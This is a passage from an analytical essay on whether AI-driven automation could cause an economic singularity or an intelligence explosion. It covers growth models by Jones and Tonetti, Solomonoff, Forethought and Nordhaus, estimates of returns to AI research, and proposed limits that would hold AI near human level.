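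The model is run with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machine productivity has grown 9.5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity.

| March 2026 version | AI continues past patterns | Everything improves like computing |
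|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person, 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth, 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher | infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

In the first case, growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 according to the paper's text, although its chart seems to show this happening in about 2060. In the second, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines eventually do every task.

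The model's explosion before 2060 doesn't depend on superhuman general AI. A machine takes over a task once it can do the task more cheaply than a person. The equations don't distinguish a cleverer machine from a cheaper one, and no single machine has to do more than one task. Together the machines end up doing everything people do, so the result supports the view that human-level machine labour is enough for a singularity.

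The date is less informative than it appears because the simulated economy is already growing at 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice as fast as American income per person has grown over the long run. In the model, an explosion comes about 40 years after the whole economy begins to improve like computing, and that improvement has not begun. If it began in 2027, the same path would reach infinity shortly before 2067. Infinite income is also impossible, as it was in Roodman's equation.

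If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth still accelerates for decades in both cases. It then falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. When AI continues past patterns, the paths with and without human-only tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures in that period whether machines would ever take over the last tasks. According to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, the path with full automation takes about two centuries to reach infinite income.

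### Why even the explosion is slow

Jones and Tonetti also derive a number, $\Phi$, for how strongly the loop feeds back on itself in the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

where $n$ is population growth. When the economy improves like computing, $\Phi$ is 2.06. A simplified version of the model then follows the same formula as Roodman's curve, with $\Phi - 1$ in place of $B$, and reaches infinity after about 22 years. The full model takes nearly twice as long because output has to wait for the slowest tasks.

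If AI continues past patterns, $\Phi$ is 0.95, and with population growth ($n$) of 1% a year, economic growth rises toward 19% a year. That would be an enormous acceleration, but the economy takes far more than a century to get close to that rate. Sustaining it also requires continued population growth. If $n$ is zero, as it would be around the projected peak in world population, the formula gives long-run growth of zero.

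The value of 0.95 is also uncertain. It depends on machines eventually earning 36% of all income, but the paper's formula for this share gives 41% when $\sigma$ is 0.3. That would raise $\Phi$ to about 1.13 and make growth explode in this case too. The printed 36% fits $\sigma = 0.2$, so the March paper may mix numbers from two versions of the model.

### How the figures have changed

In the case that continues past patterns, projected income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above it in March. Jones (2026) put it at 15% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk in May. The computing case changed more between the two versions, with growth in 2040 rising from 9.6% to 13% and income in 2050 from about 7 times the trend to more than 23 times. Forecasts that change this much within two months are useful for showing how the model works, but not for predicting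 when a transition will happen.

The newest version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 23 November 2026), apparently treats tasks as even harder to substitute. Neely (2026) reports two of its results in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*. Making tasks worth 1% of output ten times as productive raises total output by less than 1%, while making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts it by 68%. The 68% loss implies a $\sigma$ of 0.2, since at 0.3 the loss would be about 39%.

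Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also seems to use 0.2. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by 19%. This is almost the same as the earlier result, although cognitive labour now makes up half of all inputs rather than a third.

Jones doesn't rule out a large acceleration. The abstract of the essay describes faster growth as "distinctly possible" once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the published text, Jones adds that growth could then exceed 5% a year. (Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, but had finished the essay before the company made contact.)

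### Working around a weak link

One reply to Jones and Tonetti is that $\sigma$ rises when people have more time to adjust, and Neely's figure of 68% is for the moment when something breaks. Neely also describes a failure at Delta in November 2026, when the airline's system for calculating the weight and balance of aircraft stopped working. More than 1,000 flights were late while crews did the calculations by other means. With a few months' notice, the airline could have trained people to do this quickly, and the same failure would have cost much less.

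Over decades, firms can also redesign their products. If fitters are scarce, the kitchen company can sell cupboards that customers assemble themselves, and then more designs do lead to more kitchens. Jones and Tonetti allow for this only indirectly. Their list of tasks is fixed, so a new way of installing a cupboard counts as higher productivity at an old task.

This reply seems right, but $\sigma$ would have to rise a lot to change the conclusion. At $\sigma = 0.5$, perfect automation of cognitive work still adds only 50% to output, or more if the displaced workers find other jobs. Computing's share of income has also been falling for 25 years, long enough for a good deal of redesign. Since that share fell while computing got much cheaper, the long-run elasticity was probably still below 1.

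### Buying and building other things

*AI anxiety*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that as machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and in-person experiences, where output depends on human time. Economists call this the Baumol effect. People could instead buy less of whatever needs scarce human work. If fitted kitchens stay expensive while robots make everything else nearly free, customers might choose more of everything else.

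Because of the Baumol effect, measured total output can grow far more slowly than the most automated sectors, since statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated factories doubles every year, but their products have become so cheap that they account for only 10% of spending. If the other 90% does not grow, total output grows by about 7% a year. That is a strong boom for the economy as a whole, even though the output of goods such as steel or computing power is exploding. Whether this counts as a singularity depends on which quantity is supposed to accelerate.

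The blogger Bayesian Investor has what seems to me a better objection... 

namely that the tasks left to people may not be ones that growth needs. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that will resist automation for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. None of these limits how fast robots can build more robots. If machines did every task in mining, energy, construction and the making of machines, that part of the economy could grow as fast as in Binder's calculations, whatever happened in kindergartens.

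On this view, an economy can take off only if machines can do every task in the loop that makes more machines, regardless of how many tasks are automated in total or how good the best machine is. That is a weaker condition than full automation, but it is still demanding. Jones and Tonetti also list rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal, and a boom in factory construction would need plenty of electricians and dealmakers. There would also have to be demand for what the factories produced.

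### Automation that comes sooner than past data suggest

The simulations assume that machines will keep taking over tasks roughly as they have since 1950. In the past, engineers had to develop a separate machine for almost every task, so the hardest tasks have been slow to automate. Bayesian Investor expects that general-purpose robots able to learn new tasks will match a typical worker by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such systems.

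Coey (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Estimates from the last 40 years may not hold once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, because new ideas might then become easier to find. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Their number would grow with investment rather than births, so the slow growth of human labour would hold back fewer tasks.

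The speed of automation matters even when its total effect is limited. The 48% gain from automating cognitive work and retraining everyone would mean growth of about 2% a year if it took 20 years, but about 22% a year if it took two. This may partly explain why growth in Epoch AI's model becomes so fast long before full automation. This burst ends when the gain is complete, unless machines have learned to do more by then.

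Slow progress so far could also be a poor guide to future progress. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), passing work back and forth between people and AI is costly, so automating one step may bring little benefit until AI can also do the steps next to it. AI can then take over a whole chain of work at once. But a single step that is hard to automate can also delay the benefits of automating the steps next to it.

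Other models show that weak links don't necessarily stop automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they collect data from the work they do, and they keep taking over new tasks even though the tasks are complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions another model, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Neither result shows how fast automation will advance.

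Jones's favourite counterexample to rapid change is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since the robot races of the mid-2000s. The example is a fair warning that physical work can be slow to automate, but it is less clear that later tasks will take as long. Engineers built the early self-driving systems only for driving, and a system that already understands most of the world may need much less time to learn each new job.

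### Whether superhuman AI would remove the last links

In the argument so far, research is one task among many. But a machine that is far better than people at designing robots could use that ability to automate all the others. Jones's slides describe such a scenario. AI first automates most programming, then supplies billions of virtual research assistants that run 100 times faster than people. These assistants invent better chips and robots, and the robots take over physical work.

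The model's assumptions make this scenario unlikely. It has a single stock of ideas, which raises the productivity of machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey objects that firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. If fitters were the only workers the kitchen company still paid, a robot that could fit cupboards would be worth more than any further improvement in design software. Research in the model also uses the same mix of tasks as the production of goods, so AI can't automate research before the rest of the economy.

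Research also has weak links. Aghion's co-author Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that if some steps in research are hard to improve, they limit how much research gains from using AI in the other steps. Charles Jones gives deciding which hypothesis to test as an example of work that people still have to do. Machines may be able to take that over, but they can't make a new alloy wear out faster in a durability test. Someone also has to build each new design of robot hand and try it on real cupboards before a factory makes a million of them. Better designers would need fewer trials, but probably still some.

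The designers might not have to be superhuman. The virtual assistants in Jones's scenario get most of their power from numbers and speed, which would make them superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense. Bayesian Investor thinks that robotics now mainly needs computing power, data and fairly ordinary hardware engineering, all of which people and human-level machines could supply. Superhuman AI would be necessary only if building more machines involved a task that no robot designed by human-level engineers could do, however many engineers there were and however long they had, and nobody has identified such a task. Superhuman AI could still greatly affect when a takeoff happens, because Jones and his critics mostly disagree about whether the last bottlenecks will take ten years or fifty to remove.

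## Whether human-level AI would soon become superhuman

Even if human-level machines could start a singularity, superhuman machines might follow so soon that only its first stage would happen without them. Good and Chalmers expected this because they thought each generation of machines would design a better one. Researchers have since restated this argument as a condition on research, one that can partly be measured.

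### When research speeds itself up

Let $A$ be the level of AI technology and $E$ the effort that goes into research on it. Most current models use the equation that Kremer borrowed from Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,E^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ (Kremer's $\psi$) is the effect of extra research effort, and $\phi$ is again the effect of existing technology. Now suppose that machines do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many machine researchers, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$, which rises as technology improves if

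$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1$$

Roughly, $r$ is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles once. If $r$ is above one, each doubling of technology comes sooner than the last, and if it is below one, each takes longer.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, work through a case where $r$ is above one. They average estimates from three fields of AI and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\phi = -0.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. With these numbers, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

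If $\lambda = 0.83$ and $\phi = 0$, then $r$ is below one, at 0.83, which is the value one study found for computer chess. Each doubling then takes about 12% longer than the one before.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Ninth | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1.39$ | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| $r = 0.83$ | 4.5 months | 5.1 months | 5.7 months | 12 months | 68 months |

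The first case may be too fast even if $r$ is right, because a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists more often assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17.

In the second case, progress slows to about a third of its original pace, but software still becomes 512 times as efficient in under six years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equates a roughly thousandfold gain in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) with one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A jump of that size from human level would probably produce superhuman AI. So $r < 1$ rules out an explosion but may delay superhuman AI by only a few years.

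Both cases also leave out an initial boost in the amount of research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

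### More researchers or better ones

In these models, an explosion can happen without any superhuman mind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if $A$ measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the same computers run ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He considers this a kind of lower bound, since the AI researchers could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent.

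Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under the usual equation, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to spread their work over more tasks.

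Tadepalli measures AI capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete. That time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. His $r$ for capability is 3.45, well above one. His $r$ for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown at about the same rate as the research workforce.

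When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, 49% of the simulations produced an intelligence explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

His definition of capability doesn't mention superhuman ability either. A system could do every research task as well as a good researcher and no better. But it is hard to see why developers would stop there if a better system would find improvements that a larger number of human-level ones would miss. Machines would stay at human level only if going further were unusually difficult or somebody prevented it.

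### Solomonoff's machine researchers

The model of machines joining the computer science community, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also works entirely by adding researchers. Let $C$ be the size of that community, counting both people and machines, and $x$ the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If the community spends at a constant rate $R$ on machine researchers, then

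$$\frac{dC}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = aC$$

where $a = \ln 2/4$, so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as only the original community works on it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $C\,dC = (R/a)\,dx$. Integrating this and substituting for $x$ gives

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}(C^2 - 1) + R$$

The $C^2$ term makes the community infinite at a finite date for any positive $R$.

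| $R$ | Community doubles after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 years | 11.0 years |
| 0.01 | 15.1 years | 21.4 years |

(Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, and Sandberg repeated those figures. They are slightly higher than the equation gives.)

With the smallest budget, the community would double in size over the first 15 years, then grow to infinity in a little over six more. Solomonoff didn't expect infinite growth, but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely. In the equation, the community reaches that size only about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

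Solomonoff's model has no diminishing returns. In the notation above, $\lambda$ and $\phi$ are both 1, so $r$ is infinite. A more realistic value of $r$ for computer chips is about 5. Putting $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = 0.8$ into his equations moves the end date for the middle budget from 11 years to just under 15, so his result does not depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. The model also omits the time needed to build chips, and this omission matters more.

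In an afterthought, he predicted that a machine with $n$ times the capacity of a human would be much more than $n$ times as productive. His reason was that scientists communicate through speech and writing, which carry little information, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. If he was right, owners would gain by merging their human-level AI researchers into larger machines, which would probably be superhuman.

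### Software, chips and factories

How soon AI surpasses people depends on which part of AI development it speeds up. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a leading model takes about three months and smaller adjustments take much less time. New chip designs take many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build.

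Forethought expects machines to take over the three loops in that order, so it describes three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Type | What AI has to automate | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | months | about 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | many months | about 75% | 10<sup>18</sup>-fold |
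| Full-stack | both, and chip production | years | about 90% | 10<sup>23</sup>-fold |

The chances and limits are rough guesses. The chances assume that machines have already taken over the work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. The last column counts only energy available on Earth.

A software explosion needs no robots or new factories, so AI could become superhuman while the rest of the economy hardly changed. A full-stack explosion needs much the same machines as the industrial explosion that Davidson and Binder studied. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip-design loops are too weak to speed up progress on their own, so AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace until robots have built enough chip factories. Output could grow very fast during that time, with machines only moderately better than people.

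As with growth modes, a minimum delay between generations of AI prevents ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but Ord shows that growth can still be very fast. Suppose each generation's ability equals the previous generation's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. At three months per generation, this takes one year. Training time may therefore prevent infinite ability without keeping machines near the human level for long.

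### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether the software loop accelerates depends on $r$, and most estimates are close to the threshold:

| Field | Best estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The figures for language models and vision come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They consider an explosion plausible on these numbers but say that the measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect. For example, they counted researchers by counting authors on published papers. If scientists in neighbouring fields also contributed, and those fields grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong.

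The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly during the years they cover and some software improvements work well only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains at high computing power but fairly small ones at low computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, progress might have been slower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise $r$.

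Returns on research have been much higher for chips. Forethought reports that each doubling of spending on hardware research has coincided with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Part of that spending pays for equipment, so the return on researchers' thinking alone would be lower.

For the wider economy, $r$ is probably well below one. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth accelerates if doubling all workers and capital raises output by at least 60% without new ideas. At 60%, technology must improve by 25% for output to double (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), which implies an $r$ of about 0.32. An economy with machine labour can accelerate even with so low an $r$ because it also builds more workers and factories, while a software explosion has only a fixed stock of computers. Economic growth could therefore accelerate even if AI research did not.

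*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, and concludes that total research labour would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. That conclusion depends on how the slowdown is defined. Dividing the yearly increase of 2,400% by 100 leaves 24%, which is still about six times the growth rate of human research. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, AI research effort would grow by only about 3% a year.

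### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and twenty million of them might have to wait for the same machines. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model the two are good substitutes, so a shortage of computing power would not stop an intelligence explosion. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems. The elasticity of substitution is then about zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computers.

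More efficient software does not solve this problem by itself. If it makes training ten times cheaper, companies can train systems ten times larger, and a realistic experiment costs as much as before. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can learn what works at large scale from small tests. They sometimes can, since developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. Chan and colleagues think nobody has enough data to settle the question.

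A shortage of experiments would also make the quality of researchers more important than their number. If a laboratory can run only a hundred large experiments a year, a researcher who chooses them well is more useful than another million average researchers. The shortage would therefore slow progress but strengthen the incentive to build superhuman researchers.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists other reasons why an acceleration might end early, including a shortage of training data and AI systems whose skill at research doesn't carry over to other work. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, does not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming. It concludes that it "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration", which is a weaker claim than saying one is likely.

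### How far AI has sped up AI research

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A second measure is more informative because writing code is only part of research. AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that the company calculated these figures by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one.

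A share of 26% is still far from an explosion. If that work took no human time and the staff moved to the remaining 74%, they would get through about 1.35 times as much. At 90% they would get through ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times. This calculation leaves out the help that people get from AI with the rest of their work. Most of the speed-up would therefore come as the share approaches 100%, so a rise of 25 percentage points in five months matters more than the present level.

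AI's research ability is also uneven. AI systems have found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety, and they sometimes predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. If recent trends continue, they think AI could automate several-month research projects by mid-2028.

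### Thorstad's objections

One of Thorstad's main reasons for rejecting an intelligence explosion is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, keeping Moore's law going took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the researchers.

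That seems right, but it doesn't show that $r$ is below one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or some 21 times over that period. An eighteenfold increase in effort is only about four doublings, so Thorstad's example gives an $r$ of about 5. Each improvement got harder, but if every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would still have accelerated. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same general reply about software, where the numbers are much less favourable to acceleration.

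Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This is a good objection to forecasts of machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people, since it is unclear what that would mean. It is a weaker reason to expect machines to stay near the human level, because steady gains in chess ratings were enough to take programs well past the world champion. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games, so a linear rise in rating is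 an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. To support the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this comparison is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easiest, and that it confuses intelligence with skill at design. He makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed that computers had doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant research effort.

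The modern estimates of $r$ avoid Bostrom's mistake, because they count the growth in effort. But they share some of the weakness in Chalmers's argument, since they cover only a short period and $r$ could fall as the easier improvements run out. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below one and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

How much this matters depends on how much AI has to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates would probably be enough to take human-level AI past the best people at most intellectual tasks. It would fall far short of putting AI as far above people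 as people are above mice, which is the kind of claim Thorstad mainly attacks.

### Which would come first

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a test for how suddenly AI would transform the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

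A smooth acceleration passes the test easily. On Roodman's curve, for example, the four-year doubling would finish more than five years before the first one-year doubling began. Growth fails the test if it jumps from a few per cent a year to a doubling every year with little in between.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that somewhat weaker AI would transform the economy and accelerate growth before strongly superhuman AI arrived. He still expected superhuman AI to follow. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, reports that he considers an intelligence explosion "very likely".

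Passing the test would not show that growth came before superhuman AI. With an $r$ of 1.39, software improves 512-fold in 17 months, whereas Binder expects that reorganising the economy for fast growth would alone take several years. Superhuman AI could therefore exist in laboratories before output had doubled over a four-year period, and the doublings might still occur in Christiano's order because factories take time to build. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes roughly this sequence, with AI systems first improving one another and then spreading through the economy.

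Growth is more likely to come first if $r$ is below one, if experiments need ever more computing power, or if cheap machines that do only part of the economy's work spread widely before anyone automates AI research. The last condition now looks less likely than it did in 2018, since AI companies are automating their own research early. They have the data, understand the work, and do most of it on computers.

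### Holding AI near the human level

Governments or companies could also stop AI from becoming superhuman. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider limits on how fast AI capabilities may increase, tools to check that companies and countries comply, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. Ord mentions monthly limits on AI progress, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

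Such limits would not have to stop machine labour. A country could copy human-level machines, build robots and let output double every year or two while forbidding anyone to train a more capable system. Countries would give up much less this way than by banning machine labour, so governments might find it easier to agree on. If the limits held for just the five to ten years that an industrial boom might need to get going, a singularity in the economic sense would have happened without superhuman AI.

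Enforcement would get harder every year. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a system that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 20 in a little over three years. Regulators who watched only the largest data centres would soon miss most of the relevant projects. They would also have to restrict research on efficiency, but that research makes human-level AI workers cheaper, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to continue it.

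It is also hard to say what the limit should be. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a system good enough to do nearly every job would surpass the best people at many of them. A rule against any superhuman ability would therefore ban useful machines, but one that applied only to systems superhuman at nearly everything might take effect too late. A narrower rule against machines that are better than people at AI research would target the feedback loop directly. But companies could still run human-level AI researchers faster or in larger numbers, which could be enough to keep progress accelerating if $r$ is above one.

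Rivalry between countries would make such a limit harder to maintain, as it would a ban on machine labour. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also use the rules to hold back every company except one it favoured. A limit lasting a few years seems possible if the main AI powers wanted it and could inspect one another's data centres. It would be much harder to keep AI near the human level for decades while an economy full of machine researchers kept growing.

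## How to tell whether a transition has begun

Governments that wanted to limit AI, or prepare for an economy that doubles every few years, would need early signs that growth was accelerating. Total output is a poor early sign because a new kind of growth starts in a small part of the economy. The Yale economist William Nordhaus therefore looked for quantities that should change sooner.

### Nordhaus's tests

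Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, dates a singularity from the moment the economy grows by more than 20% a year. His model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The other is labour, with all remaining capital lumped in with it. Output then grows at the rate

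$$g_Y = \alpha\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where $g_A$ is the rate at which information capital improves, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of the amounts of capital and labour, and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to information capital.

If $\alpha$ is small, even very fast progress in computing adds little to growth. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 on, yet American growth did not speed up. The important question is whether $\alpha$ rises or falls, which depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, firms spend a shrinking share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth falls back towards the growth of labour. If it is above 1, $\alpha$ rises towards 1. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and its growth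 rate rises without limit, though output stays finite at every date. With an elasticity of 1.25 and 10% improvement a year, growth in Nordhaus's simulation exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

A transition should show up in shares of income before it shows up in growth. Suppose that information capital earns 5% of all income, the elasticity is 1.25, and its quality and quantity together grow by 12% a year. After ten years, its share of income is about 6.3%, a rise of a quarter. Overall growth is only 0.15 percentage points higher, too little to distinguish from the effects of an ordinary business cycle.

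Nordhaus applied one test to consumer spending and six to production, all with American data:

| Quantity | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods whose prices fall fastest | takes a growing share | share fell slightly | fail |
| Productivity growth | speeds up | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with no acceleration | fail |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | pass |
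| Price of capital goods relative to wages | falls ever faster | fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | fail |
| Capital per unit of output | rises rapidly | fell slowly | fail |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rises towards 100% | rose, mainly through software and research | pass |
| Wages | grow ever faster | growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | fail |

Neither of the passed tests is strong evidence. Nordhaus didn't know why capital's share of income was rising, and part of the rise may come from housing or measurement errors. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which would happen in about 2100, give or take 20 years, if the trend since 2000 continued. The share of information capital had even further to rise. His figures for information-processing equipment and intellectual property add up to 4.6% of private capital in 1960,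 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012, so most of the increase came before the Internet.

Growth speeds up if consumers shift their spending towards the goods that improve fastest, but the effect is small. In Nordhaus's example, computers' share of consumption rises from 2.0% to 2.6% in a decade, roughly as it did after 2000, and this raises overall growth from 1.20% to 1.26%. Nordhaus also concedes in the revised version of the paper (2017) that shifts in spending alone cannot produce a singularity, since total growth can never exceed the growth of the fastest sector.

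### Transitions that the tests would miss

Nordhaus designed the tests for an economy in which ever better computers gradually replace other inputs. The kind of economy Binder describes, where robots build factories and factories build robots without any new technology, would fail several of the tests.

Output per hour of human work is a better measure to watch than total factor productivity, which Nordhaus used. Total factor productivity ignores growth that comes simply from more capital or labour. If robots, factories and output all doubled every year, it would not grow at all, while output per hour of human work would soar. Information capital might become a *smaller* part of total capital, because most of the investment would go into construction and machinery. Wages need not rise either, since a robot that does the same job for less limits what employers will pay.

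Capital's share of income would rise in both kinds of economy, which makes it the most useful of the seven tests. The make-up of investment would be a good test to add. Machinery is a far larger part of output in Binder's automated economy than it is today, and government statisticians would see much of that change before the economy had doubled once.

Nordhaus's dates are less useful than his list of quantities. The dates depend on the assumption that computers will keep replacing other inputs about as easily as before, but a machine that can do an entire job for the first time breaks that trend.

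### Readings since then

American growth still shows no acceleration. In 2026, Jones described it as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The income share of computing equipment, which is close to what $\alpha$ measures, should rise in a transition, but it fell to 3.0% of business income in Jones and Tonetti's data. Those data end by 2023, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI.

Nordhaus's trend implies that capital as a whole should earn about 45% of American income in 2026. A figure near that would leave his date of 2100 unchanged. For the share to reach 80% by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.5 percentage points a year, five times as fast as it did after 2000. A rise that fast would be obvious within two or three years.

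### Mathematics

AI's capabilities have changed far more than the economy has. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems, on 20 November. AI also does more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

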